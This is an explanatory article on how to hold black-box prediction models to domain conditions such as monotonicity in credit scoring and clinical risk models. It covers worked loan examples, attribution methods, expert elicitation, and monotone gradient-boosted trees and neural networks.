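# Making a black-box model respect its context, at a small cost in accuracy

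## What it means to hold a black-box model to its context

In decision support, a person uses a model's output as advice and then makes the decision. For example, a loan officer looks at a predicted risk of default before approving a loan, or a doctor consults a computed risk score before ordering a scan. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow the path from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it closed. The advice can be accurate on average and still break a rule that everyone in the setting takes for granted, such as the rule that missing another payment doesn't make a borrower safer. Researchers have found several ways to impose such rules, some of which change the model and some of which change only the explanation of it that the user reads.

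### A loan model with a fault

A hypothetical lender has a model that takes an applicant's number of late payments and the share of their income spent on debt, and returns a probability of default. The lender cannot see inside the model but can query it, and eight queries give this table.

| Late payments | Predicted risk, debt at 20% of income | Predicted risk, debt at 40% of income |
|---|---|---|
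| 0 | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |

The lender declines anyone whose risk is above 25%. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the same arrangement at real institutions, though a person guided by the model often makes the final decision. Ruth has no late payments and light debt, and her risk is 4%. Omar has two late payments and heavy debt. His risk is 30%, so the lender declines him. Ines has the same debt as Omar and three late payments, but her risk is 20% and she gets the loan. Omar would also have got a loan if he had made one more late payment.

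A model can learn this pattern from genuine records. Suppose each prediction is the default rate among past borrowers of the same kind. Of 40 past borrowers with heavy debt and two late payments, 12 defaulted (30%). Of 10 with heavy debt and three late payments, 2 defaulted (20%). The lower rate could be due to chance, since one more default would have raised it to 30%. The borrowers with three late payments could also have been safer than their record suggests, if staff lent to them only when something else in the file was reassuring.

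The same fault occurs with real data. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a model on records of Taiwanese credit card users and found that it predicted a lower risk of default for people five to six months behind on their bills than for people two to three months behind. Only 122 of the training examples were people three or more months behind, and the model had fit the noise in their average.

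### What an explanation does with the fault

A post hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to explain a model's prediction. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want such explanations, because applicants they decline are entitled to know why. The most common kind is an attribution, which divides the prediction among the inputs.

With two inputs, we can do the calculation by hand. Nair and colleagues start from a reference applicant whom the lender would accept, and here we use Ruth. To find the share of late payments in Omar's risk, we replace Ruth's late payments with Omar's, once at his level of debt and once at hers, and average the two changes: ½[(30 − 8) + (15 − 4)] = 16.5 percentage points. The same steps give 9.5 points for debt. The two shares add up to 26 points, the gap between Omar's 30% and Ruth's 4%. For Ines, the shares are 9 points for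 late payments and 7 for debt.

These figures are faithful because they all come from the model's own outputs, but they are easy to misread. A loan officer who sees only Ines's file learns that late payments raised her risk by 9 points, which sounds right. The fault appears only when the officer compares her file with Omar's. Ines has one more late payment than Omar, yet late payments add 9 points to her risk and 16.5 to his. The fault is also plain when Omar is the reference applicant for Ines, because late payments then contribute minus 10 points and debt contributes nothing. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that an explanation can match its model closely and still be poor because the model is poor.

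Between Omar and Ines, the late-payment share changed by ½[(20 − 30) + (10 − 15)] = −7.5 points. Each bracket is the change in the model's predicted risk when a third late payment is added and debt is held fixed. If the model never lowered the risk in response, neither bracket could be negative and the share could not fall. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) proves this for any number of inputs. So with this attribution method, the baseline Shapley value, a falling share proves that the model is at fault and has to be repaired.

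Other methods do not support the same inference. Chen's counterexample uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference case. Take the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which rises whenever x₁ rises. With x₂ at 1, moving x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.75, but the share credited to x₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. An auditor who concluded from that fall that the model breaks the rule would be wrong, because the fall comes from the explanation method.

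### What a condition can bind

A context condition is a requirement that the setting places on a model's behaviour or reasons. It may come from expert knowledge, law, physics or policy. Once someone has written it precisely enough for a computer to enforce or check, it is a constraint. The rule that Ines's case breaks is a monotonicity constraint. In Wang and Gupta's notation, with z for the input in question and x for all the others, a model f satisfies it when

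f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

Credit specialists treat the monotonicity constraint as more than a summary of the data. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls it "normative rather than statistical", meaning the lender would keep it even if the records of ten past borrowers contradicted it. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) claims that without it "even the most accurate ML model will not be accepted".

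A condition like this one constrains the model's behaviour. A version of the invented model that obeys it predicts a 28% risk for applicants with two or three late payments and heavy debt, and 14% if their debt is light. Omar and Ines now receive the same predicted risk, and both are refused. The attribution needs no separate correction, because late payments account for 15 points in both cases.

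The guarantee holds only when the other inputs are fixed. The model still rates someone with three late payments and light debt (14%) as safer than someone with one late payment and heavy debt (16%), and this breaks no rule. The constraint also doesn't make a score fair. As *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns, it fixes the direction of an effect but doesn't determine how error rates differ between groups of people.

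A condition can also restrict the reasons a model relies on. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it could give a correct answer for a useless reason. The lender might face a similar problem if its model also received the branch where each applicant applied, and one branch served a town whose factory had closed. The branch might predict default quite well, but the lender's policy may be to judge applicants on their own record.

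*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) expresses such a policy mathematically. Let g(h, x) be the explanation of model h at case x, and C(x) the set of explanations that people would accept for that case. The model satisfies the policy if g(h, x) lies in C(x) for every x. For the lender, g would be the attribution, and C(x) would contain only attributions that give the branch a share of zero.

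Constraints on a model's behaviour and constraints on its reasons overlap. If g is the model's slope and C(x) requires a non-negative slope for late payments, the definition reduces to monotonicity, at least for smooth models. In practice, the guarantees differ in strength. Pukdee and colleagues have people state the acceptable explanations for only a sample of cases, so on new cases the trained model meets the condition approximately and on average. The approach also depends on g being a sound measure of what the model uses.

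Finally, a condition can bind nothing except the explanation shown to the user. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, leave the model exactly as it is and change the search for an explanation. Their method looks for a counterfactual, the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision, and it minimises

(size of the change) + λ × (size of the change in inputs outside the user's knowledge),

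where λ sets how much the user's knowledge counts. In their example, a patient at risk of diabetes hears about exercise and weight instead of grams of blood sugar. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) likewise brings background knowledge in while computing an explanation, with no retraining.

This is harmless when several explanations are true and the method picks the one that the user can follow. If the model is faulty, however, it can hide the fault. Suppose Omar asks what would have got him the loan, and the model would have approved him with either one fewer late payment or one more, which are changes of equal size. A filter that forbids advice to miss payments leaves only the sensible answer. Omar learns something true, but the loan officer sees nothing odd and the model continues to approve Ines. For this reason, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguishes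 faithfulness, which is agreement with the model (many authors call it fidelity), from alignment, which is agreement with prior knowledge. When the model violates prior knowledge, an explanation of the violation cannot be both faithful and aligned.

### The general form and the price

All conditions that bind the model share one mathematical form. Let H be the set of models that training could return, let H_C be those among them that satisfy the condition, and let R(h) be the expected error of model h on new cases. Ordinary training looks for the lowest error in H, and constrained training looks for the lowest error in H_C. The price of the condition is the difference:

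price = min R(h) over h in H_C − min R(h) over h in H.

The most accurate model in H_C cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model in H, since every model in H_C is also in H. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) make this argument about requiring a model to be interpretable, meaning simple enough to read directly. They use almost nothing about interpretability except that it shrinks the set of permitted models, so the argument applies unchanged to late payments.

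The loss in accuracy can easily be zero, or close to it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) considers the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best. A condition on the model increases error by more than that margin only if it rules out every model in the set. The set is often large and varied, because many models that behave differently fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call underspecification.

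If we assume for now that the invented lender's past borrowers represent everyone it will ever serve, it can calculate how much accuracy it loses under the monotonicity constraint. Of the 50 borrowers with heavy debt and two or three late payments, 14 defaulted (28%). Another 50 had light debt and two or three late payments; 6 of the 40 with two late payments defaulted, as did 1 of the 10 with three (14% overall). These pooled rates are the best predictions the constraint allows. Over these 100 people, the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rises by 0.001, from 0.160 to 0.161. If the lender has 900 more borrowers with at most one late payment, whose predictions do not change, the rise over the whole portfolio is 0.0001. The loss is small because so few people are in the part of the table where the model went wrong, but the change means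 that Ines is refused a loan she would otherwise have received.

A real lender has only a sample, so the constraint can sometimes improve measured accuracy. If the true default rate for people like Ines is 35%, the unconstrained model, which relied on ten borrowers, is off by 15 points and the constrained one by 7. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that, in general, the best model in a smaller set is worse, but noise in the data is less likely to lead to a poor choice from that set. Wang and Gupta found that the constraint raised test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60% with two inputs but lowered it from 82.02% to 80.86% with 24, a drop they attribute to the luck of the sample. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) reports relative losses in AUC of between roughly zero and 2.9% across five credit datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random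 non-defaulter.

A condition that constrains only the explanation does not change H, so it cannot reduce H's accuracy. Fazelpour notes that such methods involve no trade-off with accuracy, but that doubts remain about the reliability of the explanations. Any loss is in fidelity, which an accuracy table does not show.

### Four options for the practitioner

The lender could keep its unconstrained black box and attach explanations to it. The predictions would not change, and someone would have to notice the fault by comparing files such as Omar's and Ines's.

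It could instead train a black box with a monotonicity constraint, which common software for this kind of model can enforce during training. Explanations can still be added afterward. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) works through a credit example with a monotone model and Shapley attributions. The constraint guarantees monotonicity, though the model remains unreadable.

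The lender could also replace part of the black box with readable rules. It might decline anyone with three or more late payments and send everyone else to the model. Ines then gets a reason she can check, but Omar still gets a number from a model nobody can follow. Dziugaite and colleagues cite Tong Wang's 2019 work on this kind of "interpretable partial substitute."

The lender could instead replace the black box with a fully interpretable model. Guidotti and colleagues include decision trees, rules and linear models among those that people can read. But a readable model can still violate the condition. The model that favoured Taiwanese borrowers five to six months behind was a sum of one-variable curves, which anyone can plot, and it still needed the constraint. The advantage of a readable model is that a person who looks at the curve will see the dip.

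The literature has no common name for the choice among these options. Statisticians write about shape constraints, and Koklev uses the phrase "price of monotonicity". Pukdee and colleagues write about explanation constraints, and Jeyasothy and colleagues write about integrating prior knowledge. Chen classes monotone credit models as "science-informed" machine learning, along with models that obey the conservation laws of physics. Philosophers and policy writers mostly discuss the accuracy–interpretability trade-off, and bank supervisors ask whether a model is "conceptually sound".

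## Choosing the conditions and writing them as constraints

The condition on late payments was easy to choose, because nobody at the lender would dispute it. Most conditions take more work. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conditions on systems built from language models by origin: technical limits, law, an organisation's own procedures, and professional judgement. Professional judgement, unlike law, often isn't written down, so somebody has to ask the professionals and turn their answers into something a computer can check. A constraint in the wrong direction makes the model ignore a real effect.

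### Six kinds of condition

The table gives an example and a formal statement of each kind. As before, f is the prediction, z the input in question and x the other inputs. The symbol aⱼ stands for a change a person makes to input j. The examples about working hours, accounts and dependants come from *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind | Example | Formal statement |
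|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Another late payment never lowers the risk | f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for δ > 0 |
| Excluded input | The branch makes no difference | f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for all z and z′ |
| Limit on interactions | Late payments count the same at every level of debt | log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(late payments) + f₂(debt) |
| Logical rule between inputs | Someone without a job works no hours | weekly hours ≤ 168 × employed, where employed is 0 or 1 |
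| Feasible range | An applicant has between 0 and 10 accounts | xⱼ is a whole number from 0 to 10 |
| What a person can change | An applicant can't change their number of dependants | aⱼ = 0 |

(The inequality for hours corrects the one that Lawless and colleagues print, which has the two inputs swapped.)

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the lender's original model, a second late payment added 6 points of risk when debt was light and 14 when it was heavy. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) limit interactions by building a model from one curve per input plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. The model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs. The researchers chose that number by cross-validation, but an expert could instead name the permitted pairs.

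Logical rules, feasible ranges and limits on change describe people, so by themselves they place no restriction on a model. They begin to bind it when someone adds a demand about predictions. Lawless and colleagues define an applicant's recourse as the set of changes that are open to that person and would turn a refusal into an approval:

Recourse(x) = {a : f(x + a) = 1 and a is in A(x)},

where f = 1 means approval and A(x) holds the changes the person could make. If the set is empty, the refusal is fixed whatever the person does. A lender could require that no applicant ever receives a fixed refusal, and that would be a condition on the model. If it used the same rules only to filter the advice given to refused applicants, it would constrain the explanation and leave the model alone. Lawless and colleagues also use the word "monotonicity" for an input that can only go up, such as age. That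 is a limit on what the person can do and has nothing to do with how the prediction responds.

### All else equal

A monotonicity constraint restricts how predictions change with one input while the others stay fixed, and people rarely think about their experience that way. Suppose the lender wants to add each borrower's credit limit to the model and looks up 2,000 past borrowers.

| | Small credit limit | Large credit limit |
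|---|---|---|
| Low income | 108 of 900 defaulted (12%) | 16 of 100 defaulted (16%) |
| High income | 2 of 100 defaulted (2%) | 36 of 900 defaulted (4%) |
| Everyone | 110 of 1,000 defaulted (11%) | 52 of 1,000 defaulted (5.2%) |

At either level of income, customers with large limits default more often than those with small limits. Across all customers, those with large limits default less often, because the lender gave large limits mostly to people with high incomes. A loan officer who thinks back over these customers will therefore say that people with large limits are safer, and a constraint based on that statement would be in the wrong direction. In a model that includes income, the correct constraint is that a larger limit never lowers the risk when income is fixed.

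If the lender drops income from the model, only the bottom row is left and the correct direction reverses. The correct direction for an input therefore depends on which other inputs the model uses, and someone has to check it again when those inputs change.

The same thing happens with real patients. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of heart disease built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes drugs to lower her blood pressure, it predicts an 11% risk over five years. If we change only the drug entry, to show that she doesn't take them, the predicted risk falls to 8%. This is probably because past high blood pressure, which was not an input, had led doctors to prescribe the drugs and had also damaged the patients' health. A cardiologist who insisted that the drugs never raise the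 predicted risk would be right about what the drugs do, but would overlook that the people who take them tend to be less healthy.

An input can also mislead because the model includes its consequences. A study of more than 17 million British adults found a lower rate of covid deaths among current smokers than among non-smokers, with the other inputs fixed. Those inputs included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so fixing them hid part of the harm. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that fixing respiratory disease can also skew the comparison, because a non-smoker with lung disease is more likely than a smoker with it to have some other weakness, perhaps genetic, that makes covid more dangerous. Because of the study's finding, policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

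### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a condition that seems obvious comes from a mid-1990s project described by Caruana and colleagues. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program, which learned readable rules, found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

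Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they had no way to find out what similar mistakes it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem using data on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. Their readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, but it again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps also because they get earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues proposed setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?*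 (2022) describes the milder edit, made with a physician on the research team. After this edit, the model gives asthmatic patients an average risk.

Whether the edit is right depends on what the hospital wants to know. Here are some invented death rates:

| | Under usual care | If sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 8% | 25% |
| No asthma | 11% | 13% |

A hospital forecasting how many of its patients will die needs the first column. Asthma lowers the risk there, so a constraint that keeps the model from reflecting this makes the forecast worse. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the second column, where the right condition is that asthma never lowers the risk.

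Imposing that condition on a model trained on data from usual care doesn't produce the second column. The closest fit the constraint allows gives both groups the same risk, between 8% and 11%. The asthmatic patient, who has a 25% chance of dying if left at home, therefore appears to be at ordinary risk.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the core problem was the model's target rather than its asthma term. The model predicted survival with inpatient care, but its users wanted to know about survival without it. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be close for low-risk patients, but it failed for patients with asthma. It also fails for any other input that prompts doctors to treat a patient more intensively, whether or not anyone notices. *Target specification bias, counterfactual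 prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) identifies a similar problem and defines the right target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care.

One remedy is to add the missing information. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the data recorded how intensively doctors treated each patient, a retrained model would probably show asthma raising the risk. A doctor might then enter "no intensive care" and see the predicted risk without it. van Geloven and colleagues warn that this works only if the other inputs account for the reasons doctors chose the treatment, and if none of those inputs is a consequence of the treatment. They recommend building models to predict the risk under each available treatment, which requires either randomised trials or methods of causal inference. Until such a model is built, the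 asthma constraint is a reasonable stopgap for admissions. It removes a dangerous error in one input but leaves the predicted risks too low.

### Asking the experts

Once the lender has settled what the model is for, it can ask its credit officers whether each input raises or lowers the risk. It should ask several of them separately, so that a senior officer doesn't sway the rest, and state in each question what stays fixed. For example, it could ask whether, of two applicants with the same income and the same late payments, the one with the larger credit limit is riskier. If five officers all agree that late payments raise the risk, the lender has a constraint. If they split three to two over the credit limit, it should leave that input unconstrained and let the model learn the effect from the data.

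Researchers who consult only one expert can't see whether experts disagree. *COVID-Net Biochem* (Aboutalebi, Pavlova and colleagues, 2023) modelled covid survival and kidney injury after removing inputs that clinicians considered irrelevant, but only one clinician, with over eight years' experience, judged the models' explanations. Another clinician might have removed different inputs.

Next, the lender compares each direction with the data. It can train a model without constraints and see how the prediction moves when only the corresponding input changes. It should use only the training data for this, because test data used to choose the constraints can no longer provide an unbiased measure of the constrained model's accuracy. When the experts and the data disagree, either may be wrong. The invented lender's records contradicted its officers' view of a third late payment, but that evidence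 came from only ten borrowers.

The numbers in the data must also follow the real order of what they measure. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who compiled the data entered every normal heart rate as 0. Any constraint on the order of heart rates would then place a normal rate below a dangerously slow one.

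### Comparing clinicians with the data

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, turned the comparison between experts and data into a training method. They first trained a model made of simple rules to predict death in hospital, using 17 inputs from each of 24,508 intensive-care cases at one hospital. This model kept 126 rules, each of which picks out a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and poor responsiveness. Fifteen clinicians then rated each group's risk relative to that of the whole sample, on a five-point scale and without seeing the true death rates. This took them 41 minutes on average, far less than reviewing the individual cases would have taken.

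The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate. The gap between the two ranks measures the disagreement about a rule. One version of the method throws out the rules with the largest gaps. A softer version keeps every rule but shrinks its weight according to a penalty, which in its basic form is

penalty on a rule = (gap between its two ranks) / (spread of the clinicians' ratings).

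A disagreement with the data thus counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another.

Some of the largest gaps exposed errors in the data. Clinicians expected a very low responsiveness score to mean a high risk of death, but the data did not show this, because the database gave the lowest possible score to patients on a breathing tube, whose responsiveness nobody could test. Among these patients 19% died, compared with 28% of low-scoring patients without a tube. In other cases the clinicians seem to have been mistaken, as when they overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fair condition.

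Removing disputed rules made the model less accurate on test cases from the same data, but more accurate on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on patients from the four following years. The model also needed only about 400 training cases to reach its best performance, compared with 800 for the full set of rules. Accuracy fell, however, when only the 53 least disputed rules remained. A developer who uses ordinary held-out data to decide how much weight to give the experts will usually give them none, because their knowledge helps only once conditions change.

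Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. They predicted when children in intensive care could come off a breathing tube, using 46 rules rated by 25 clinicians. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, which could be chance. At a second hospital it rose from 0.791 to 0.799. These figures are for the best of several expert-weighted versions, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. The results for the most disputed rule are more informative. No child in its group came off the tube successfully in the training data, yet clinicians gave the group one of the best chances. In later cases, 20% of the group succeeded at the first hospital and 40% at the second.

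The method depends on keeping the number of rules small enough for people to read. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, which applies a similar approach to early warnings in intensive care, starts with 3,198 rules and uses a statistical filter to cut them to 389 before experts review them.

### Rules that have to make sense

Some expert knowledge already exists in a form computers can read. An ontology, for example, is a structured vocabulary that records how the terms of a field relate logically, such as that every drug treatment is a treatment of the body. *ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022) uses an ontology to restrict the rules that a model may learn about programmes to help people stop smoking. The data cover 1,198 groups of participants from randomised trials, with 77 inputs such as average age, who delivered the programme and whether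 it included medication.

Training starts with 100 rules. Each rule gives every input, and the negation of every input, a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the rule ignores it. The training objective adds penalties to the usual prediction error. For two inputs j and k, where j implies k, the penalty is

the sum, over all rules, of min(weight of j, weight of k).

The penalty disappears when every rule leaves out at least one of the two inputs, so a rule that mentions both drug treatment and treatment of the body will tend to lose the redundant one. The same formula discourages contradictions, such as a rule that combines a drug in pill form with a programme without pills. Further penalties discourage long rules and half-included inputs. Glauer and colleagues treat all of these as soft constraints and strengthen them gradually during training.

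On unseen trials, the resulting rules predicted outcomes better than a random forest, a linear model and the project's earlier system, and slightly worse than a neural network. The paper shows the errors in a chart without giving the numbers, and it doesn't test whether practitioners understand the rules. Logical consistency is also a modest requirement. One learned rule raises the predicted outcome when a trial's authors have a competing interest with a drug company. The rule is short and free of contradictions, but a health service can't act on it.

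### Excluded inputs and their stand-ins

A lender can exclude an input just by deleting a column, but other inputs can carry the same information. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability* (Nanfack, 2022) gives the example of a bank that removes race from its data but keeps the district where people live.

Suppose the lender deletes the branch from the model's inputs but keeps the postcode. It has 200 past borrowers with identical payment records and debts, 100 from each of two branches. At the first branch, in the town with the closed factory, 20% defaulted, and at the second, 10% did. Ninety of the first branch's borrowers live in the north of the region, as do ten of the second's, and within each branch the default rate is the same in north and south. A model given only the postcode predicts 19% for the north and 11% for the south. The average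 prediction is then 18.2% for the first branch's borrowers and 11.8% for the second's, so deleting the branch narrows the gap only from 10 points to 6.4.

The stand-in can be much harder to spot than a postcode. The original data in the study by Gennatas and colleagues had no column for breathing tubes, but a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood acted as a stand-in for one. Clinicians considered high values a good sign, and among patients without a tube who had high values, only 4.6% died. But most of the patients with a recorded value had a tube, and 13% of those with high values died. The study's random forest and a model of the clinicians' ratings both ranked this measure as the most important input, but for different reasons. The researchers later used the other inputs to predict who had a tube, and were right 97% of the time. The lender could run the same test on its branches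 before relying on a deletion.

The timing of the deletion also matters. If the pneumonia researchers had removed asthma and retrained the model, related inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease could have absorbed its effect. Setting the asthma term to zero after training leaves the other curves unchanged.

The lender can rarely delete every stand-in for the branch, because late payments themselves may differ between branches. It can instead place the condition on the predictions, requiring that applicants with the same payment record and debt receive the same average prediction at both branches. To check this, the lender must keep recording each applicant's branch, even though the model never receives it.

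## Building conditions on behaviour into training

Once the lender has settled its conditions, it can train a model that obeys them. Researchers have developed this most fully for monotonicity, and the method depends on the type of model. Monotonicity is easier to enforce in gradient-boosted trees, which are common in credit, than in neural networks. It is harder in a neural network because each input affects the output along many paths, and no single weight determines the direction of its effect.

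### The monotone tree algorithm

A decision tree sorts borrowers with yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has more than two late payments. Each question is called a split, and each group at the bottom is called a leaf and holds one number. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In a loan model, the total is the log-odds of default, which a fixed, increasing formula turns into a probability. To choose a split, the program tries each input and cut-off, computes the best-fitting value for the borrowers on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the error most.

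The monotone version adds some steps whenever the program considers a split on a constrained input. For late payments, which must never lower the risk, it works like this:

1. Compute a value for the left group, with fewer late payments, and one for the right group, with more. If a value lies outside the bounds inherited from higher up in the tree, move it to the nearest bound.
2. Reject the split if the left value is above the right value.
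3. If the split goes ahead, take the midpoint of the two values.
4. Make the midpoint a ceiling for every later leaf in the left branch and a floor for every later leaf in the right branch.

A split on an unconstrained input skips steps 2 to 4, and both of its branches keep the bounds they inherited. Koklev notes that two standard programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, restrict splits and bound leaf values, while a third, CatBoost, also adjusts the leaf values after each round of boosting.

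Suppose the program first tests a split between two and three late payments, with values of 0.4 on the left and 0.1 on the right. It rejects this split because more late payments would lower the score. A split between zero and one gives 0.1 and 0.5, which is the right order. The midpoint, 0.3, becomes the maximum for any later leaf for people without late payments and the minimum for any later leaf for the others. If the program then splits the people without late payments by debt, and the best-fitting values are 0.05 and 0.35, it lowers the second to 0.3. If it tests the split between two and three late payments again, now within the right branch, the values might be 0.7 and 0.1. The program raises the 0.1 to the minimum of 0.3, but rejects the split again because the order is still wrong.

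The finished tree must be monotone, meaning that if two applicants differ only in their late payments, the one with more never gets the lower value. Only a split on late payments can separate two such applicants. If none does, they land in the same leaf. If one does, the applicant with fewer late payments goes left, where every leaf is at or below the midpoint, and the other goes right, where every leaf is at or above it. Since every tree is monotone, their sum is too, and converting the sum to a probability keeps the order.

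The argument doesn't depend on the data, so the guarantee covers applicants unlike any past borrower. But it allows a model's output to stay the same when an input changes. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, which tests models on synthetic records of credit exposure over time, found that the scores of monotone tree models stopped changing once inputs moved beyond the range of the training data. A lender's model might likewise predict the same risk for eight late payments as for fifteen.

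The guarantee also applies to individual columns of data, but the events a loan officer thinks about can change several columns at once. A new late payment, for example, may change both the number of late payments in the past year and the number of months since the last one. The lender has to constrain both columns, so that predicted risk rises with the first and falls with the second. If a worse record never moves any column in its less risky direction, and the model is monotone in every column, then a worse record never lowers the predicted risk.

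### Where the midpoint rule is too strict

The midpoint rule can forbid predictions that monotonicity allows. The table expands an example from *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) and shows the correct scores for four groups of borrowers, a third of whom have heavy debt.

| | Few late payments | Many late payments |
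|---|---|---|
| Light debt | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Heavy debt | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The scores rise with late payments at both levels of debt, so a monotone model could match them exactly. But if the tree splits first on late payments, the two branches have values of 0.3 and 0.6, with a midpoint of 0.45. When the program later splits the left branch by debt, it has to lower the heavy-debt leaf from 0.7 to 0.45.

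*mBART (2016)*, which describes a statistical model built from monotone trees, defines the requirement in terms of neighbouring leaves. A leaf's value must be no higher than that of any leaf bordering it on the higher side of a constrained input, and no lower than that of any leaf bordering it on the lower side. The heavy-debt leaf with few late payments borders only the heavy-debt leaf with many, whose value is 0.8, so monotonicity allows it a value of 0.7.

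Auguste and colleagues wrote two looser rules for LightGBM. The faster one uses the actual values on the other side of the split as bounds, instead of the midpoint, and updates them as the tree grows. In the example, the left branch starts with a ceiling of 0.6. After the right branch divides into 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling for the whole left branch becomes 0.5, so the disputed leaf gets 0.5. The slower rule keeps separate bounds for different parts of a branch. Only the 0.8 applies to people with heavy debt, so the leaf gets its correct value of 0.7. In the worst cases this rule takes about twice as long.

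The order of the splits matters too. If the tree had split on debt first and late payments second, even the midpoint rule would have produced all four correct scores. Auguste and colleagues therefore add a penalty that discourages splits on constrained inputs near the top of the tree, where each such split restricts the most leaves. At one setting, the penalty rules out these splits on the first two levels, halves their measured benefit on the third and cuts it by a quarter on the fourth.

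Auguste and colleagues tested the rules on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They constrained the prediction to rise with age, years of education and working hours. The faster rule combined with the penalty reduced the prediction error by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% once the model reached its best performance, so the midpoint rule's excess strictness did little harm on this dataset. The trees had at most five levels, and the researchers expect larger gains with bigger trees.

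Requiring each tree to be monotone is also stricter than necessary. If one tree's output falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as an input increases, and another's rises from 0 to 0.5, their sum still rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The programs rule out such combinations because they build one tree at a time, and nothing ensures that a later tree will offset an earlier one's decrease.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

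A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The oldest way to make a network monotone is to allow only non-negative weights. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) explains why this works. A unit's output changes with each input at a rate equal to the slope of the activation times the weight. The usual activations never slope downwards, so if the weight isn't negative, the output can't fall when the input rises. Further layers only multiply and add these rates, so the network's output can't fall either. Training can keep the weights positive by adjusting an unrestricted number w and using exp(w) as the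 weight.

The restriction must apply at every layer from input to output. MonoNet applies it only from a hidden layer onwards, so its output is monotone in learned features, and late payments could still raise or lower the predicted risk. Inputs that need no constraint can have first-layer weights of either sign.

Non-negative weights restrict the network more than monotonicity requires. With ReLU activations they produce only convex functions, so each extra late payment must add at least as much to the log-odds as the one before. Suppose the effect levels off, and the true log-odds of default are −3.0, −2.0 and −1.5 for zero, one and two late payments. A convex function that matches the values for zero and two late payments can give at most their average, −2.25, for one. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show this problem by fitting x³ between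 −1 and 1, a curve that bends downwards in its left half. Increasing the number of units from 2 to 32 barely improved the fit.

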